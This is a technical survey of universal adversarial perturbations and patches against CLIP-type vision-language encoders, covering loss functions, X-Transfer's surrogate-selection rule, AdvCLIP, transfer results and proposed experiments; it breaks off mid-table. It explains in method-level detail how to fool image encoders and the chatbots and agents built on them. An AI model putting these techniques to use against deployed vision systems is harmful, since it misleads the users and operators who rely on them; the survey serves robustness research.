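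Similar class names give an untargeted attack more ways to succeed, but they make a targeted attack harder because the classifier may choose a class similar to the target instead. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* attributes its lower success on ImageNet to classes that resemble its target, "hen", such as "partridge" and "rooster". In one example, a classifier gave a perturbed monkey photograph a 35% probability of showing a hen and a 26% probability of showing a partridge. Averaged over the victim models, "hen" was among the top five labels for 95.4% of images but came first for only 67.1%.

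That attack needs the class list during optimisation. The attacker encodes all the class names with CLIP, then optimises the perturbation to move images towards the target name and away from the others. If CLIP doesn't represent a name well, the attacker can describe each class with a few pictures instead. The team reports success rates above 90% with four pictures per class. This makes the attack usable on specialised lists, but an operator who later replaces the list removes the labels the attack was designed for.

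### One chosen text against eight lists

Huang and colleagues' targeted attack doesn't need the operator's class list. They chose ten target texts, six of them from earlier research, and computed a separate pattern for each. To test a pattern, they added its target text to each dataset's class list as an extra option and counted how often the classifier chose it. The results for the patterns made with 64 encoders are averages over the ten texts and nine victim encoders.

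| Dataset | Class names to beat | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.8% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 98.9% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 92.7% |
| Food101 | 101 | 79.6% |
| SUN397 | 397 | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 57.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 54.5% |
| Mean | | 80.4% |

The mean of 80.4% is good evidence that one pattern can work across many class lists. Results vary between datasets much as they did for the untargeted attack, except on STL-10, which was the hardest dataset for the untargeted pattern but is one of the easiest here.

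Targeted success on STL-10 can be high even if the classifier still labels many images correctly in normal use, partly because the targeted test adds the attacker's text to the class list. The list is short, so few class names could match the image better than that text. Without the added text, the classifier would choose the closest listed class, which may still be the correct one.

Success was lower on Stanford Cars than on ImageNet, which has five times as many classes, so the number of competing names isn't the only factor. Every name in Stanford Cars describes a car and every photograph shows one, so the attacker's text probably has to outscore nearly 200 names that all fit the picture fairly well.

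Retrieval is a harder test of how close perturbed images get to the chosen text. Huang and colleagues placed one perturbed image in a collection of 3,900 photographs and searched with the attacker's text. Over repeated trials, the perturbed image's average rank was 167.5, so on average more than 160 unaltered photographs matched the text better. When they instead compared perturbed images with the attacker's text and MSCOCO captions, the targeted success rate was 42.3%. The perturbations usually bring an image closer to the chosen text than to a limited set of class names, but often an ordinary photograph is closer to that text, or an ordinary caption is closer to the image.

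The choice of target also affects success when the target is a real class. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, average success on CIFAR-10 across five targets ranged from 90.1% for "dog" to 98.5% for "truck". Some of the ten texts that Huang and colleagues averaged over may likewise work much better or worse than others.

### New wording for the same classes

A prompt template can change a class's text embedding without changing what the class means. "A photo of a beagle" and "an image of a beagle" should have similar embeddings, while "a sketch of a beagle" may be further away. If a new template adds the same vector to every class embedding, every class's similarity to the image changes by the same amount, ignoring the rescaling to length 1, and the predicted label stays the same. A template therefore matters only to the extent that it affects classes differently. For example, specifying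 that "crane" means a bird would move that class's embedding much more than that of "beagle".

Prompt ensembles, which average the embeddings from many templates, have a similarly limited effect in the common-shift model. If $w_k^{(m)}$ is the text embedding of class $k$ under template $m$, then, again ignoring the rescaling, the pattern adds the following amount to the class's score:

$$v\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_k^{(m)}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v\cdot w_k^{(m)}$$

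This is the average of the amounts it adds under the $M$ separate templates. Averaging can cancel an advantage that a class happens to have under one template, but not an advantage it has under all of them.

Published tests of universal perturbations don't seem to vary the prompt template alone. Huang and colleagues tested several datasets with different templates, and their results suggest that the attack doesn't depend on one particular wording. Their targeted tests may add a little more evidence. The loss formula uses the attacker's text by itself, but the test puts that text into the dataset's template. If they optimised on the bare text, the perturbations worked despite this change in wording. But the images and class names also differed between datasets, so these results don't show how much the wording matters.

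The closest evidence comes from per-image attacks. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested every combination of attacker template and victim template from a set of six. It held the images and class names fixed and averaged the results over 11 datasets. Four of the templates were ordinary: the bare class name, "a photo of a", "an image of a" and "this is a photo of a". The other two put random letters or random numbers before the class name.

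When the attacker and victim both used "a photo of a", accuracy under attack was 10.40%. It rose to at most 11.32% when the attacker switched to another ordinary template, and to 13.61% when the attacker used random letters. The table gives the results for three of the victim's templates.

| Victim's template | Same template for the attack | Worst ordinary template for the attack | Random letters for the attack |
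|---|---|---|---|
| Bare class name | 9.97% | 10.62% | 12.18% |
| "a photo of a" | 10.40% | 11.32% | 13.61% |
| "an image of a" | 10.42% | 11.16% | 13.40% |

A wrong guess among the ordinary templates weakened the attack by less than one point, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's template can use "a photo of a" and lose very little. Li and colleagues conclude that attackers need to know the victim's prompt to make their strongest attacks, and matching the template was indeed the best choice in five of the six cases and within 0.06 points of the best in the sixth.

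The victim's choice of template changed accuracy under attack by about two percentage points. When the attacker and victim used the same template, accuracy was 8.53% for random letters and about 10.5% for "this is a photo of a". The original CLIP usually classifies almost no images correctly under such attacks, so the encoder in this test was probably one trained to resist them, as in the team's main experiments.

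These results may not carry over to universal perturbations. A per-image attack with a classification loss can exploit the exact positions of the class text embeddings, so it can weaken when those positions change. A universal perturbation made with the clean-embedding loss isn't fitted to any prompt template, so rewording the prompts might have even less effect on it. But a universal perturbation leaves many images close to a decision boundary, and a small change in the text embeddings could restore some of their correct labels.

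Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, varied the attacker's prompt wording in a different setting. They used CLIP's text embeddings to train a generator that produces a new perturbation for each image, then attacked ordinary classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. The classifiers' mean accuracy fell from about 91% on clean images to 46.7% when the guiding text was "a photo of a" and 47.0% when it was "a sketch of a". Across all the hand-written and partly random templates, accuracy after the attack ranged from 46.1% to 47.8%.

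The attack was stronger with a learned prompt, in which Yang and colleagues replaced the words before the class name with 16 optimised numerical vectors. The victims' accuracy fell to 43.9%, 2.8 points lower than with "a photo of a". Rewording the prompt by hand made a difference of about one point. The victims had no text encoders, so the experiment can't show what happens when an operator changes the template.

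Operators can also search for wording that resists attacks. The method in Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, finds real words or word fragments to add before or after the usual prompt. With 100 training images per class, it had the following effect on average accuracy under per-image attacks:

| Budget | Prompt | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative loss |
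|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Hand-written | 44.92% | 31.93% | 28.9% |
| 1/255 | With added words | 50.36% | 38.32% | 23.9% |
| 4/255 | Hand-written | 32.84% | 10.08% | 69.3% |
| 4/255 | With added words | 37.78% | 14.23% | 62.3% |

Accuracy under attack rose by 6.4 and 4.2 points, but clean accuracy also rose by about five points. At 4/255, the attack removed 22.8 points of accuracy with the original prompt and 23.6 with the added words. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a better prompt for ordinary classification. The method also needs labelled images from the task, so the result isn't purely zero-shot.

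Estimates of how much learned prompts improve accuracy under attack vary widely. Li and colleagues report that a single learned "word", a numerical vector, raised it by an average of 8.5 points at a perturbation size of 4/255. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the same method raised it by at most 1.2 points at that size. The amount and kind of training data may explain some of the difference.

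Some methods called prompt learning change more than the text. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a bank of learned prompts and mixes them afresh for each test image. Several versions insert learned vectors into the image encoder as well as, or instead of, the text encoder. This also changes the image embedding, so the result doesn't measure the effect of wording. *TAME* reports 54.1% accuracy for CLIP's ViT-B/16 under AutoAttack, a standard set of per-image attacks. The effect is much larger than any hand-written template has achieved, but the method requires extra computation for every image.

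A direct test for universal perturbations would be cheap. The experimenter would

1. take one set of test images, such as ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and compute the embedding of each with and without a fixed universal perturbation;
2. keep the same class names and put them into several kinds of template: ordinary rewordings, unsuitable ones such as "a sketch of a", random letters, an average of 80 templates, and prompts learned without seeing the perturbation;
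3. classify both sets of embeddings with each template and report clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and relative loss;
4. select the images that every template labels correctly when clean, and count how many fail under each template once they carry the perturbation.

The last step corrects for differences in clean accuracy, which would otherwise make a generally better template look like a defence. The image encoder needs to run only twice per image, because the saved embeddings can be reused with any number of templates.

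The experimenter could also measure how much the attack weakens when the attacker guesses the wrong template. This would involve making several universal perturbations with a classification loss, each using a different template, and testing each one against every template, as Li and colleagues did. A perturbation made with the clean-embedding loss would serve as a comparison that uses no template. The experimenter could then use the same saved embeddings to test new class names with the template held fixed, from synonyms such as "automobile" for "car" to entirely different lists.

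## Does it work on CLIP encoders the attacker has never seen?

A universal perturbation made on one CLIP encoder usually lowers the accuracy of other encoders too, though by less than that of the original. X-Transfer, the attack by Huang and colleagues, caused a mean relative accuracy loss of 48.4% with one surrogate encoder and 75.6% with a pool of 64. Most of the improvement comes from having many encoders to choose from, rather than from X-Transfer's rule for choosing them.

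### Why a pattern weakens on a new encoder

The attacker improves the pattern by following the surrogate encoder's gradient, $g_s$, but the victim encoder has a different gradient, $g_v$. After one small step of length $s$ along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss changes by about

$$s\,\|g_v\|_2\,\cos(g_s,g_v)$$

The step harms the victim as much as a white-box step would if the cosine is 1, 30% as much if it is 0.3, and not at all if it is 0. This ignores the sign function in the usual update. Over many steps, the pattern can also overfit to the surrogate.

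*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (the HRA paper) attributes weak transfer to differences in architecture, training objective and training data, which lead models to rely on different visual features. Its results for ETU, which changes only the image, help separate these causes. The table gives success rates for caption retrieval on Flickr30K, with white-box results in italics.

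| Pattern made on | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 56.8% | 52.5% | *88.5%* | 22.6% | 20.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | *95.8%* | 37.0% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 9.8% |
| ALBEF | 26.6% | 20.3% | 10.1% | 17.2% | 13.0% |

Perturbations transfer better from Vision Transformers to ResNets than in the other direction. The ViT-B/16 pattern succeeded 56.8% of the time against ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50 pattern succeeded only 9.3% of the time against ViT-B/16. Two other image-only attacks in the same paper show the same imbalance. Huang and colleagues also found it in zero-shot classification, where patterns from ResNets did poorly against transformers but patterns from transformers could transfer to ResNets. Patterns from ViT-B encoders transferred relatively well, but no single encoder produced patterns that worked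 well against all the others.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* suggests that transformers and convolutional networks differ too much in structure for attacks to transfer well between them. This could explain weak transfer, but not why it is weaker in one direction, since the structural difference is the same both ways. Huang and colleagues think transformers are harder to fool. That fits the first row of the table, where a transformer's pattern did more damage to both ResNets than to the other two transformers.

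Transformers also seem to produce better patterns. Against ResNet-101, the ViT-B/16 pattern succeeded more often than the ResNet-50 pattern (52.5% vs. 37.0%), even though ResNet-50 is much more similar to ResNet-101. The HRA paper suggests that some models capture the features that others learn, but not the reverse. If transformers respond to most of the features that ResNets do, plus others, a pattern that disrupts a transformer might also disrupt a ResNet.

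Training may matter more than architecture. The pattern made on CLIP's ViT-B/16 succeeded only 13.1% of the time against ALBEF, which also uses a ViT-B/16 image encoder. It did far better against CLIP's ResNet-50, which has a different architecture but the same training data and objective. The comparison is imperfect because ALBEF has an extra network for combining images and text, and it takes larger images, so HRA had to resize the pattern.

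*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) also suggests that training affects transfer. It tests universal patches for infrared images on four CLIP-type encoders, including OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and one that Meta trained with the same architecture. Patches made using OpenAI's encoder as the surrogate had average success rates of 31% to 51%, depending on the surrogate dataset, compared with 13% to 28% for patches made using Meta's. If these averages include results on each patch's own surrogate, they overstate transfer, especially for the patches made using OpenAI's encoder, because those succeeded at least 94% of the time on that encoder.

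Larger transformers aren't necessarily better surrogates. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes an attack that changes which parts of an image CLIP matches to a text. Perturbations from ViT-B/32 transferred most broadly to other CLIP transformers, while those from the larger ViT-L/14 were more specific to that model.

### Choosing encoders from a pool

An attacker can make the pattern less dependent on one surrogate by averaging the loss over several. Suppose, as a simplification, that every encoder's gradient has the same length and that any two gradients have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The average of $N$ gradients, $\bar{g}_N$, then has the following similarity to the gradient of a new encoder:

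$$\cos(\bar{g}_N,\,g_v)=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho=0.1$, the similarity is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.25 for 16, 0.28 for 32 and 0.30 for 64. It cannot exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, or about 0.32. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each encoder and keeps what they share, but each extra encoder soon adds little.

Running every encoder at every step is slow, so X-Transfer uses only $k$ of the $N$ encoders at a time. Huang and colleagues treat the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. The attacker repeats these steps:

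1. Draw a batch of images, score every encoder in the pool, and select the $k$ encoders with the highest scores.
2. For each selected encoder, compute the clean-embedding loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, the cosine similarity between the perturbed and clean embeddings.
3. Average these losses and update the pattern to lower the average, using the usual sign step and clipping.
4. Update a running average of each selected encoder's loss, $R_i\leftarrow(1-m)R_i+m\mathcal{L}_i$, where $m$ sets how much the newest result counts, and add one to the number of times the encoder has had a turn, $n_i$.

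The score is an upper confidence bound, or UCB:

$$\text{UCB}_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of selections so far across all encoders. A high $R_i$ means that the pattern has barely moved that encoder's embeddings, so the rule favours encoders that the pattern hasn't yet fooled. The second term adds a bonus for encoders that have rarely been selected, because the pattern may have changed a lot since they were last used.

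The following round uses invented figures, with a pool of four encoders, $k=2$ and 400 selections so far.

| Encoder | Selections so far | Running average $R_i$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| B | 120 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| C | 80 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| D | 50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The attacker selects A, which is the hardest to fool, and D, which has been used the least. Suppose the similarities on this batch are 0.70 for A and 0.20 for D. The average loss is 0.45, and the attacker changes the pattern to lower it. With $m=0.1$, D's running average falls to 0.425 and its bonus also shrinks slightly. D's new score is 0.91, just below B's, so the next round uses A and B.

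The rule moderately favors difficult encoders. With 16 encoders and $k=4$, it makes about 5,000 selections in one pass through ImageNet. If one encoder's similarity stayed 0.1 higher than every other encoder's, the rule would select it nearly three times as often as each of the others.

### More encoders, more damage

Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine victim encoders, none of which was in any pool. Five were OpenAI's ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. The other four were SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP models, which use different training methods or data. The table shows means over all nine victims and eight datasets.

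| Pool size $N$ | Selected per step $k$ | Relative accuracy loss, L∞ | Relative accuracy loss, L2 | Targeted success, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | – | – |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 82.9% | 79.7% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 89.7% | 80.4% |

For the untargeted L∞ attack, increasing the pool from one encoder to 16 added 20.8 points, or about 5.2 per doubling. The next doubling added 4.4 points and the last one 2.0. The L2 results rise more steeply, but Huang and colleagues also reduced the penalty on the perturbation's size as the pool grew, so some of that improvement may come from larger perturbations.

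The pools in each row differ in composition as well as size. ResNets and ConvNeXts, another convolutional design, make up half of the 16-encoder pool but only 17% of the largest one, and transformers tend to be better surrogates. The larger pools also contain near-duplicates, such as three pairs of models in the 32-encoder pool that were saved one epoch apart in the same training run. An attacker could build a bigger pool, since Huang and colleagues count over 4,000 public CLIP models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but near-duplicates would add little.

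Extra surrogates also help other kinds of attack. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that success against seven image classifiers rose with the number of surrogates. With only a few surrogates, the results depended heavily on which models the attacker used. The 48.4% baseline may therefore have been quite different with another surrogate, so the exact gain from the pool is uncertain.

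*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) found that the gains can level off much sooner. Its attack on AI agents that work within a price limit succeeded against GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time with one surrogate chatbot, depending on which one was used, and 41% of the time with both. Adding a third surrogate raised this only to 43%, and adding a fourth raised it to 45%.

### What the selection rule adds

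Huang and colleagues credit much of X-Transfer's success to the reward $R_i$, which steers the attack towards encoders it hasn't yet fooled. Their own comparison of selection methods suggests a smaller role:

| Method | Mean relative accuracy loss |
|---|---|
| One encoder | 48.4% |
| Pool of 16, random selection | 66.9% |
| Pool of 16, ε-greedy selection | 69.0% |
| Pool of 16, UCB selection | 69.2% |

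The ε-greedy method mixes random choices with choices based on the reward. Random selection from the pool provides 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained over one encoder, and UCB adds the other 2.3. Huang and colleagues describe random selection as significantly worse, but they don't report how much the results vary between runs. The nearly identical results for ε-greedy and UCB do support their narrower claim that the reward matters more than the exact formula that uses it.

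X-Transfer did about as well selecting just one of 16 surrogate encoders at each step as it did with a fixed set of all 16, and it took far less computing. Variety over the whole run apparently matters more than using many encoders at once. Each step changes the pattern only slightly, so later steps with other encoders can undo a change that helps against only one.

The rule could be more useful in a larger pool, where random selection would waste more steps on near-duplicates and easy targets. In the 64-encoder pool, most of the ten encoders selected most often were transformers, including large ViT-H/14 models. Their training data came from several collections. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that variety in training data helps, though they didn't test it separately.

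A pool doesn't help every loss function, since ETU's gained nothing from the 16 encoders (48.2%).

### How independent are the nine victims?

X-Transfer's tests are black-box, but four of the nine victims have close relatives in the largest pool.

| Victim | Training data | Close relatives in the 64-encoder pool |
|---|---|---|
| Five OpenAI encoders | WebImageText | Similar architectures, but none trained on this data |
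| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | A larger SigLIP model trained on WebLI |
| EVA02-E/14 | LAION-2B | EVA02-E/14-plus, also trained on LAION-2B |
| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | DataComp | A smaller and a larger CLIPA model trained on DataComp |
| MetaCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | MetaCLIP | Four smaller models trained on the same version of MetaCLIP |

The 16-encoder pool contains only one of these relatives, the smaller CLIPA model, so its 69.2% is better evidence of transfer to unfamiliar encoders. The larger pools' 6.4-point gain may come partly from adding relatives of the victims.

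*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests per-image attacks on four versions of the LLaVA chatbot that differ only in the image encoder. One version uses ordinary CLIP, and the other three use encoders trained to resist attacks. Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP almost never worked on the robust encoders, which isn't surprising because robust encoders are harder to attack in general. But perturbations made on one robust encoder worked more often on the others, which suggests that similar training leads to similar vulnerabilities.

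OpenAI's encoders provide a cleaner test, since OpenAI never released their training data and no encoder in the pool was trained on it. Huang and colleagues give the scores for individual victims only as charts, in which X-Transfer beats the older attacks on all nine. They do give figures for two chatbots that use OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Averaged over two captioning and two question-answering datasets, the relative losses are:

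| Chatbot | One encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 27.8% | 32.5% | 40.6% | 42.5% |
| LLaVA-7B | 17.2% | 23.8% | 30.4% | 31.5% |

The damage grows with the pool even when it contains no encoders trained on OpenAI's data, so such encoders can't explain the whole gain. Most encoders in the pool are still indirectly linked to OpenAI's, because they also learned from huge collections of web images. One such collection, LAION-400M, contains image-text pairs selected with CLIP. But patterns can transfer without shared web data, as Meta-UAP's did from ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

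The mean also depends on the mix of victim encoders. Five of the nine come from one developer and share training data, and two are ResNets, which tend to be easier to fool. A test with one encoder from each of nine developers might give a noticeably different mean.

### Newer attacks and encoders

Few researchers seem to have repeated these tests. *LAMP* (2026), a paper on universal attacks against chatbots that take several images, lists X-Transfer as a baseline. Its X-Transfer figures for LLaVA, 29.6% on captioning and 31.5% on question answering, are the same as Huang and colleagues' results for their largest pool, so they probably come from the original paper rather than a new test. They also don't cover zero-shot classification.

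In *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) also find that existing universal attacks often transfer poorly between models. They blame loss functions that overlook the different roles of images and text, and report that their attack transfers significantly better than earlier ones. A better loss and a larger pool could complement each other, but given ETU's result, the combination needs testing.

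There is even less evidence for newer encoders. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* includes a small test in which its attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP's ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP-8B, 45% on a large SigLIP model and 39% on InternViT-6B. The paper calls this test preliminary and concludes that the attack partly exploits features specific to CLIP.

No published test of a universal perturbation seems to include SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP. Huang and colleagues tested their attack on the original SigLIP, but SigLIP 2 has a different training recipe, so the result may not carry over. Testing it wouldn't require a new attack, because their finished patterns are available for download. A researcher could add the patterns made with pools of 16 and 64 encoders to the same images and compare the accuracy losses. Only the larger pool contains a SigLIP model, and it contains just one,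 so the comparison would also give a first indication of how much including a related model helps the attack.

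## Can a small visible patch do the same?

When the attacker has the victim's encoder, a patch covering 3% of the image can do more damage than a faint pattern across the whole image. One such patch cut a CLIP encoder's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 62.4% to 0.1%. The effect of small patches on encoders the attacker has never seen is much less clear, because the strongest black-box results come from patches of unknown size.

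### Replacing part of the picture

A patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them:

$$x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

The mask $m$ marks the patch's area, and the pixels in $\Delta$ can have any colours.

The main advantage of a patch is that an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera. A full-image perturbation requires control of the digital image after capture. But people can see a patch, and it may fail at positions, sizes or angles not used in training. Position can matter even for digital images. CLIP's usual preprocessing crops a photograph to its central square, so a patch in the corner of a wide photograph may never reach the encoder.

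Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dealt with this by varying the placement during training. They looked for the patch $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants, and $A$ pastes the patch onto image $x$ at a random location $l$ after a random rotation and scaling $t$. They printed a patch designed to look like a toaster to ImageNet classifiers and put it on a table next to a banana. The classifier VGG-16 had been 97% confident that it saw a banana, and was now 99% confident that it saw a toaster.

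Brown and colleagues made their patch using VGG-16 and other models. In a phone app they had not trained it on, the patch worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They think patches work because a classifier must choose one label for a scene with several objects, and so learns to look for the most prominent one. A zero-shot CLIP classifier also has to choose one label, although its encoder learned from captions.

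### AdvCLIP

AdvCLIP, by Zhou and colleagues, was the first universal attack on CLIP. As in C-PGC, the attacker trains a generator, but here it produces a patch, which goes into the bottom right corner of each training image. The generator minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tpd}}+\mathcal{L}_q+\mathcal{L}_{\text{gan}}$$

The adversarial loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, separates each patched image from its clean version and from its caption. For the clean version, it is

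$$\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x_i'),f_I(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x_i'),f_I(x_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The fraction is large when the patched beagle photograph is more similar to the clean one than to the other images in the batch. Minimising the loss reduces this relative similarity. A second term does the same with captions.

The topology-deviation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tpd}}$, scrambles the relations between neighbouring images. Let $d_{ij}$ be the cosine distance between images $i$ and $j$ (1 minus their similarity), and let $\rho_j$ be the distance from $j$ to its nearest neighbour. The attacker gives image $i$ the following probability of being a neighbour of $j$:

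$$p_{i|j}=\frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\neq j}\big(2-(d_{jk}-\rho_j)\big)}$$

Suppose the beagle photograph lies 0.2 from a poodle, 0.5 from a cat and 0.8 from a truck (invented figures). The numerators are 2, 1.7 and 1.4, so the probabilities are 39%, 33% and 27%. If the patch swaps the distances to the poodle and the truck, their probabilities swap too. The loss rewards the generator for making the probabilities after the attack differ from those before it, and it makes the same comparison with the captions. Moving every image in the same direction would leave most neighbour relations intact, so this loss favours patches that affect different images differently.

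The other two losses make the patch less conspicuous. $\mathcal{L}_q$ penalises the size of the change, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gan}}$ comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell patched images from clean ones while the generator learns to fool it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the patches in their quasi-black-box setting, on classifiers that add a small trained layer to a CLIP encoder that the attacker also has. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over eight datasets, for patches made from two collections of captioned images.

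| Encoder | Patch from NUS-WIDE | Patch from XmediaNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.0 | 61.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3 | 50.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.2 | 73.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Mean | 60.0 | 60.2 |

The overall means are almost identical, but the results for individual encoders differ. On STL-10, the ViT-B/16 patch from NUS-WIDE lowered accuracy by 95.6 points, while the one from XmediaNet lowered it by only 20.9. The NUS-WIDE patch left accuracy at 2%, well below the 10% that would remain if every image received the same label, so it must have done more than push all the images towards one class.

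The neighbour loss seems to matter, since the adversarial loss alone gave poor results in Zhou and colleagues' retrieval tests on ResNet-50. AdvCLIP also did much better than Brown's method. On one dataset, it lowered ResNet-50's average precision at finding texts for images by 67 points, compared with 30 for Brown's patch.

### From 60 points to 3%

Two years later, Huang and colleagues included AdvCLIP in their zero-shot comparison and found that it had almost no effect. A patch made on ViT-B/16 caused a mean relative accuracy loss of 3.1%, and one made on ResNet-101 caused 2.8%. The two tests differed in the task, the attacker's access to the encoder, and perhaps setup details.

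The task isn't the main reason. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* tested AdvCLIP on zero-shot classification with an encoder the attacker knew. The paper also tested its own patch, which pushes images across the boundaries between captions. Both patches were 38 by 38 pixels, or 3% of the image, and sat in the bottom right corner. The team made both from the same 1,000 Flickr30K photographs. The table shows zero-shot accuracy.

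| Encoder | Dataset | Clean | AdvCLIP | Boundary-crossing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 62.4% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 81.9% | 10.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 57.5% | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 31.9% | 7.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 64.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 69.7% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
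| ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 73.9% | 20.8% |

AdvCLIP's patch reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 86% to 98% in relative terms, so a small patch can work very well against a zero-shot classifier when the attacker has the classifier's encoder.

AdvCLIP was much less effective on CIFAR-10. The team attributes this to the short class list, which has fewer boundaries between classes, so images lie farther from them. CIFAR-10 is among the easiest datasets to attack with full-image perturbations, probably because of its low resolution, but a patch leaves 97% of the picture unchanged. The short list gave little protection against the stronger patch, which reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy to roughly chance.

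Access to the victim encoder explains more of the gap. Huang and colleagues tested the two AdvCLIP patches on nine encoders, and each patch had been optimised on only one of them. Nothing in AdvCLIP's loss functions helps a patch transfer between encoders, so a drop in accuracy close to zero on the other eight is plausible.

The ninth victim was ViT-B/16, the surrogate used to make the patch, but the average looks too low to include it. The patch's mean loss on ImageNet was 2.5%, or 22.5 points in total over nine encoders. If the patch had caused a 90% loss on ViT-B/16, the other eight encoders would need an average loss of about −8%, meaning that it made them noticeably more accurate. Huang and colleagues may have left ViT-B/16 out of the average, because they describe the table of averages as a summary of their results for individual victims, and their charts of those results omit ViT-B/16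 when an attack was made on it. In that case, the low average would reflect poor transfer. If they did include it, the patch barely worked even on the encoder used to make it.

In that case, the training images are unlikely to be the cause, since Huang and colleagues used NUS-WIDE, which gave the better ViT-B/16 results in the original classification tests. The cause could also be an unlucky training run or a difference in how they scaled or placed the patch. Testing their AdvCLIP patch on ViT-B/16 alone would settle the question. Until then, the 3% figure is good evidence that this patch transferred badly, but weak evidence about small patches in general.

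### Is a patch stronger than a full-image pattern?

*Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* also compared patches with full-image perturbations made by similar algorithms on the same encoders. It tested whether the top-ranked caption for a Flickr30K image was correct.

| Encoder | Clean | L∞ limit of 10/255 | L2 limit of 2,000 | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
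| ViT-B/16 | 82.2% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.6% | 41.0% | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.3% | 42.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% |

The patch outperformed the full-image perturbations by a wide margin on all three encoders. The team suggests that these perturbations may lose some of their effect when they push pixel values past black or white, because the software then clips those values by an amount that varies between images.

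A simpler explanation is that the patch makes a bigger change. It replaces 4,332 pixel values. If each differs from the original by about 100 steps, the L2 size of the change is about 6,600, more than three times the limit for the full-image pattern. The patch is stronger under the limits researchers usually choose, but those limits don't allow equal amounts of change.

### Patches made from many encoders

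Huang and colleagues also used their encoder pools to make patches, and here the attacker doesn't fix the patch's shape or position in advance. The attacker optimises the mask along with the pattern, and each mask value can be anything from 0 to 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\big(TV(m)+TV(\Delta)\big)$$

The term $\|m\|_1$ adds up all the mask values, so a larger $\alpha$ penalizes large patches more. $TV$ (total variation) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the last term keeps the mask and pattern smooth.

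The patches caused mean relative accuracy losses of 49.9%, 55.9% and 96.0% with pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that larger pools make stronger attacks. However, they also reduced the penalty on patch size each time the pool grew, as they did with the penalty $c$ in their L2 attack. Only the L∞ attack used the same budget for all pool sizes.

| Pool | $\alpha$ | Patch loss | $c$ | L2 loss | L∞ loss |
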